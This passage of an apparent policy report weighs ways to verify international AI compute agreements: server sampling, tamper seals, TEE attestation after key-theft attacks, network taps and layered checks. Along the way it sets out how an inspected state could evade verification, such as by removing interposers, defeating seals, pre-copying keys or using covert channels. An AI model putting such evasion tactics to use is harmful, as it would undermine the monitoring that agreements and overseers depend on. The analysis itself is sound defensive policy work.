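Google's data centers have armed guards, biometric locks, constant surveillance and six layers of access control, according to the same essay. These measures protect a cloud customer well, because the company that hires the guards wants to keep attackers out.

Data center guards only check whether a person has permission to enter, and the owner gives that permission. If the owner is the attacker, the guards will admit a technician carrying an interposer and stop an outside inspector, and the owner can delete the camera footage.

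Guards can delay inspectors by force. In June 1991, Iraqi personnel fired warning shots when UN inspectors tried to reach a convoy carrying uranium-enrichment equipment near Fallujah. At a data center, a polite delay at the gate may give staff enough time to remove hardware. If removing a board takes five minutes, ten technicians could remove one from each of 100 servers in 50 minutes. To prevent this, the verifier would need its own guards or monitoring equipment inside the building.

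### Opening a sample of servers

Inspectors don't have to open every server to find out whether the state is using boards such as DDRop's. They can open a random sample, and the calculation is the same as for sampling log entries. If k of N servers contain a board and the inspectors open m, the chance of finding at least one board is about

1 − (1 − k/N)ᵐ

With 10,000 servers, 100 boards and 300 servers opened, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The formula slightly understates the chance, because inspectors would not open the same server twice. The table below corrects for this.

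| Servers with a board, out of 10,000 | Chance of finding one by opening 300 | Servers to open for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | About 295 |
| 13 | 33% | About 2,060 |
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |

Sampling therefore works well only for exposing large deceptions. The figures in the table also depend on inspectors recognizing every board they see. If they failed to recognize half of them, the chance of finding at least one of the 100 boards would fall from 95% to about 78%. A state could make its boards harder to spot by building them into ordinary-looking memory modules.

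The inspectors also have to prevent the state from removing boards before they can inspect them. Opening 300 servers at half an hour each would take five teams 30 hours. Since technicians normally have to shut down a server to remove a board, the verifier could forbid restarts from the moment it announced the visit. It could then start by opening any servers that stopped answering its requests.

None of these measures can detect that the state has already copied a key. The number of tampered servers, k, might be only 1 even during the theft. It falls to zero once the state removes its interposer, and inspectors could then open all 10,000 servers without finding anything.

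### Seals

A seal could reveal such a theft afterward by showing that somebody had opened the server. It must be hard to open and reclose, or to replace with a copy, without leaving a trace, but it doesn't have to keep anyone out.

Few seals meet that standard. Roger Johnston's group at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and later at Argonne, studied 244 kinds of seal, including some for nuclear safeguards, and found ways to defeat all of them. One practiced person needed 1.4 minutes on average to defeat a seal, and half of the seals took less than a minute. Expensive seals were not reliably better than cheap ones. The testers had time to practice, as a state would. Johnston argued that better training for inspectors and small changes in how they used seals would have stopped many of the attacks.

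Johnston also proposed a seal that holds a secret and erases it when somebody opens the seal. An ordinary seal has to preserve the evidence of a break-in until the inspector returns, which gives the intruder time to repair the seal. With Johnston's design, the intruder has to recreate information that no longer exists, as with a casing that erases its keys.

Repairs would complicate the use of seals in a data center. If each of 10,000 servers needed one repair a year, technicians would have to break about 27 seals a day. Someone the verifier trusted would have to watch each repair and apply a new seal. Otherwise, the state could steal a key during a routine repair, such as replacing a fan.

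Seals also can't reveal that the state stole a key before inspectors applied them. On Intel servers, the verifier could require a factory reset just before sealing. The essay on permissionless TEEs explains that this gives the machine a new identity, so quotes signed under the old one no longer match a current register. AMD's VCEK comes from a seed fixed in the chip, which a reset doesn't change. If the state might already have an AMD processor's seed, the verifier would need to have that processor replaced with one it had bought and kept until sealing.

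## Whether an AI agreement can rely on chips the inspected state holds

Researchers designing verification for AI agreements have mostly avoided relying on the inspected state's chips alone. Some propose adding inspectors or waiting for stronger chips. Others propose monitoring equipment that does not depend on the state's processors, or accept that cheating is possible and try to make it too risky. Several of these proposals predate the key thefts of October 2025, which weaken some proposals much more than others.

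### Inspectors and the chips already in use

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assumed that a well-resourced state would try to defeat the verification checks. Eleven months before TEE.fail, they warned that existing AI chips "may not be sufficiently secure" against such a state. For chips that report their own location, they called protecting the private key the main security issue, because anyone who extracts it can fake the location.

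Scher and Thiergart's main remedy is physical access. Inspectors could count the chips in a data center and install cameras without waiting for new technology. They could also restrict the cables. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to everything else. The slow connection could carry the text that a model reads and writes, but not the far larger volume of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. A stolen signing key would not help the state exceed this limit, because the cable's capacity doesn't depend on the key.

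The restriction suits an agreement that bans only very large training runs. At the speed assumed in the earlier data-center example, 128 chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 90 days without needing the slow connection.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues would still use attestation, but only on hardware that both sides had inspected and then monitored continuously. The verifier could also send each machine a cryptographic challenge every few seconds, so that shutting down a server to insert an interposer would leave a gap in the answers. Harack and colleagues note that this works only if the state has not copied the machines' keys, and suggest having inspectors present at installation.

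Continuous monitoring would work fairly well for a new server that inspectors had watched since it arrived. But if the state had owned a server for a year before the agreement, it might already have copied the server's key to a laptop, which could answer every challenge on time. Monitoring is also less effective against software attacks such as Mior, which don't require physical access to the machine. The state would have to restart the server to load its altered BIOS, but it could explain one restart as maintenance.

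Harack and colleagues doubted that confidential computing, their term for TEEs and related technology, would be robust enough for agreements between states. They called for research into how well it resists extremely sophisticated attackers. The attacks in this report provide an unfavorable answer to part of that question.

### Whether there is time for new chips

Petrie's off-switches, the thousands of small security blocks scattered across each AI chip, would avoid the problem of stolen keys by keeping no secret on the chip. Each block works in the same way:

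1. The block generates a random number and sends it to an outside authority.
2. The authority signs a license for that number with its private key.
3. The block checks the license using a public key built into its wiring, then increases its usage allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance. When it reaches zero, the block stops the part of the chip it controls.

Opening the chip would reveal only the public key, which cannot be used to sign a license. The licenses would also limit how much computing the state could do, even if its records were false. If the authority issued licenses for 60 days of work, the chips would stop after 60 days of use. But the licenses would not show what the chips had computed.

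Petrie suggests that later versions could also sign a log of the work they had allowed. That would put private keys back on the chip, because a block needs one to sign anything. Thousands of separate keys might still help if the verifier required signatures from many blocks at once.

Petrie aims the design mainly at a non-state group with about $1 billion that secretly tries to unlock at least 10,000 chips, and treats a state that openly attacks its own chips as a more ambitious case. A state that cheats on an AI agreement fits neither case, because it would have a government's resources but act in secret. It might also need only a hundred chips, so a design that made unlocking 10,000 impractical could still fail to stop the state.

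New chips would also take years to come into use. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use, and found that those most needed for treaties are the least mature. For meters built into AI chips, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development, then 4 more years before enough of the new chips are in use. If manufacturers began at the end of 2026, enough would be in use some time between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

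Retrofitting existing chips could be faster. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version of flexHEG, the tamper-resistant casing described in the previous section, in less than two years and then add it to those chips.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers. It argues that research cannot wait until governments know which rules they want, because the equipment takes too long to produce. But it lists protection against tampering by well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an unsolved problem. A government that started building today would therefore commit to a design before anyone knew whether it could withstand such attackers.

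### Whether anyone can check the maker's work

Gloria Z's 2026 essay is more hopeful about TEEs. It discusses the recent attacks and calls key extraction through an interposer "relatively low-hanging fruit" in a treaty. But it describes the security problems as "numerous and fixable" and identifies the lack of hardware auditing as the biggest problem. A verifier cannot examine how Intel, AMD or NVIDIA designs and makes its chips or handles their keys.

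Gloria Z recommends open hardware, whose designs anyone can inspect. OpenTitan and Caliptra, two projects that publish designs for security components, show that this is possible. Several parties could share the job of certifying keys. Companies might pay for much of the work, because customers want AI services that can prove they keep data private. But Gloria Z concedes that companies gain little from also defending those services against a hostile state.

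Publishing a design does not prove that a factory followed it. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and Harack and colleagues know of no way to image them all without destroying the chip. They also know of no way to prove that two chips are identical, so taking one apart reveals little about another. Rival governments could jointly make simpler chips on older production lines. Those chips would be too slow for frontier AI but fast enough for many monitoring devices.

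Auditing would not have prevented TEE.fail, because Intel itself had described the underlying weakness in 2021. Auditing would probably help more with flaws the maker has not noticed. The ETH Zurich team found several such flaws in AMD's processors, which it chose to examine partly because AMD had published source code and documentation.

An agreement that began next year would have to use processors from the current manufacturers, and a verifier would have to trust both those companies and the governments with power over them. If the agreement were several years away, the parties could support the development of open components and pay specialists to attack them.

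### Monitoring equipment under joint control

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft that MIRI published in 2026, Cankaya proposes a system that needs no chip both sides trust. Each government would rely only on processors made in its own country and would still distrust the other's after inspecting them. Cankaya points to nuclear arms control, where researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rivals could both trust and succeeded only with very simple devices. One review Cankaya quotes found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system.

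The system would monitor the cables instead of asking the AI servers what they did:

1. The verifier installs a network tap, a device that copies passing traffic, on the cable between a group of AI servers and the outside world. The tap hashes everything that crosses the cable.
2. The tap sends the hashes to both sides. The state recalculates them from its own copy of the traffic to make sure the tap is sending nothing else.
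3. Later, the verifier chooses some hashes at random, and the state has to supply the original data to an isolated set of computers inside its own data center.
4. These computers fall into three groups. The state trusts one group, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Each group checks the data against the hashes and reruns the AI work.
5. The computers release a result only if all three groups agree.

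Extracting every PCK in the building would not help a state cheat this system, because it would still have to explain the traffic that crossed the cable. It could not pass off a forbidden file as a harmless one, because it could not find a harmless file with the same hash.

Both sides would need to inspect only simple optical parts, such as a splitter made by fusing the glass cores of two fibers so that light from one also enters the other. The splitter contains no circuits or software, so an inspector can check it with a microscope.

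The design still requires a protected signing key, but moves it from the state's server to the verifier's tap, which is also in the state's building. If the state's engineers could spend a week alone with a tap, they could try the same kinds of glitches and probes that researchers have used on other chips. Cankaya therefore makes physical security a precondition. Both sides would track who enters the data center and which devices they touch, watch the taps' cabling, and take random parts away for examination. A government that refused such access could not use the system.

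The state might also communicate with the servers by radio or through the power lines, bypassing the tap. Cankaya considers it realistic to keep such hidden channels below a few kilobits a second, but not to eliminate them. At one kilobit a second, a channel carries about 10.8 megabytes a day. Sending out a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take about 250 years. But the same channel could carry roughly 1.8 million English words a day, so the state could still give hidden instructions to a model inside and receive its answers.

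The tap also cannot detect work that stays within the group of servers. As an optional check, the verifier could fill the servers' memory with random data and request pieces of it within a strict time limit. A server can read its own memory in about 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server takes one or two microseconds. A stolen key would not make the answers faster. But Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a device on the network can reliably tell one server's memory from another's, and filling the working memory of a whole group would take tens of minutes.

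Cankaya wants the equipment to be ready within weeks or months and to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. For the $600 million cluster in the earlier cost model, that means less than $60 million, ideally less than $6 million. Nobody has built the complete system, and the draft leaves open how to install the taps securely, how to power them, and where to put the verifier's end of the connection.

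Harack and colleagues also propose recording hashes of network traffic. They think monitoring devices outside the AI chips might take as little as several months of focused work to develop, though they see many unanswered questions about using them on a large scale. Even if that estimate is a year or two too optimistic, this approach could be ready well before a new generation of chips replaces the old one.

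### Combining methods

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) proposes six layers of verification so that an agreement does not depend on any one of them. The first uses security features in the AI chips. The next two use network taps and analog sensors, such as power meters, with secure computers to analyze the data. The other three use whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence agencies. Each layer, if fully developed, could in principle verify compliance by itself.

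The layers differ in how much they would suffer if the state already had its servers' attestation keys. Off-switches are included for comparison.

| Method | Depends on the AI chip's maker | Access the verifier needs | When it could be ready | Effect of stolen attestation keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation by existing chips | Yes | Inspection and monitoring, to keep out interposers | Now, on chips that support it | False reports pass |
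| Petrie's off-switches | Yes | None inside the building | After several years | None, because the main design stores no secret |
| Network taps | No | Guarded equipment inside the building | Perhaps within months | None |
| Power meters and reruns of declared work | No | Sensors inside the building | After more research | None |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | No | Contact with staff | Soon | None directly |
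| National intelligence | No | None | Now | None directly |

The WireTap and TEE.fail attacks came after Baker and colleagues published their proposal in July 2025, but weaken only its first layer. Baker and colleagues had already noted that chips in this layer face severe security challenges, including suppliers the verifier may not trust, and that governments might have to replace insecure chips.

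Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around three of the plan's six layers, the technical ones, until there has been substantial further research. Suppose each layer had a 20% chance of exposing a violation, independently of the others. All six layers together would expose it 74% of the time (1 − 0.8⁶). If the three technical layers did not work yet, the chance would fall to 49% (1 − 0.8³). The 20% is invented, but the example shows how much the plan depends on unfinished technology.

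The layers are also not entirely independent, because whistleblower programs and interviews both depend on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. One technician could extract the keys for all thirteen servers in the earlier example, so a small forgery might get past both. Harack and colleagues add that a state could keep witnesses away from interviewers or hire only people it trusts.

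Harack and colleagues suggest running two technical approaches in parallel. One relies on keys in the inspected state's chips and the other on devices attached to the network, so breaking one need not compromise the other. But both send their evidence to a neutral data center, where jointly approved software checks it. An attacker who controlled that data center's computers could falsify the results of both.

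### Whether it is enough to catch cheating late

Ansari argues that governments should stop asking for tamper-proof hardware. Ansari's proposed standard would make evasion more expensive than compliance for companies and criminal groups, and would ensure that a state left evidence if it attacked its own chips. Inspectors could find that evidence in the chips or in contradictions between registers. Ansari's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons.

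If a state removes plutonium from a declared site, inspectors can compare the amount left with the records, but copying a key from a chip leaves nothing missing. Ansari's paper dates from April 2026, but its discussion of SGX names attacks from 2020 and earlier, and its assessment of states concentrates on laboratories that open chips one at a time. The TEE.fail attack, by contrast, leaves the processor closed and undamaged, so evidence of it would have to come from a seal or camera already in place.

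Cankaya also accepts that some cheating will be possible, but bases deterrence on the state's fear of discovery. A rational state will not cheat if

p × L > G

where p is the probability of getting caught, L is what the state would lose, and G is what it hopes to gain. If secretly training a model were worth $1 billion to the state and exposure would cost it $5 billion, the verifier would need more than a 20% chance of catching it.

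Cankaya adds that a secret cheat has to stay hidden every time, because the verifier needs to catch it only once. The argument is strong for boards such as DDRop's, which may have to stay in a server for months. If each monthly inspection had a 5% chance of finding one, the chance of finding it at least once in two years would be about 71%. The argument is much weaker for stolen keys, because repeated searches find nothing once the state has removed its equipment. The verifier would then have to catch the false records through outside evidence such as power use.

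Even then, the state could call a discrepancy a malfunction. Cankaya wants the two sides to study common faults in advance and agree on how to investigate them and reach a finding of either error or deliberate cheating, but such an investigation takes time.

The acceptable delay in detecting a violation depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent. The IAEA has traditionally aimed to detect the diversion of separated plutonium within about a month, because a state could turn it into weapon parts within weeks. The equivalent period for AI depends on how many chips the state diverts. The 100 diverted GPUs in the earlier example would need a little over 100 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, but 1,000 would need less than 12 days.

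A verifier that analyzed its evidence once a year could still expose either violation and impose a penalty. That might deter a government that feared sanctions, but it would do little to deter one that wanted the model badly enough to accept them, because by the time the violation was exposed, the state would have the finished model and could have hidden copies anywhere.
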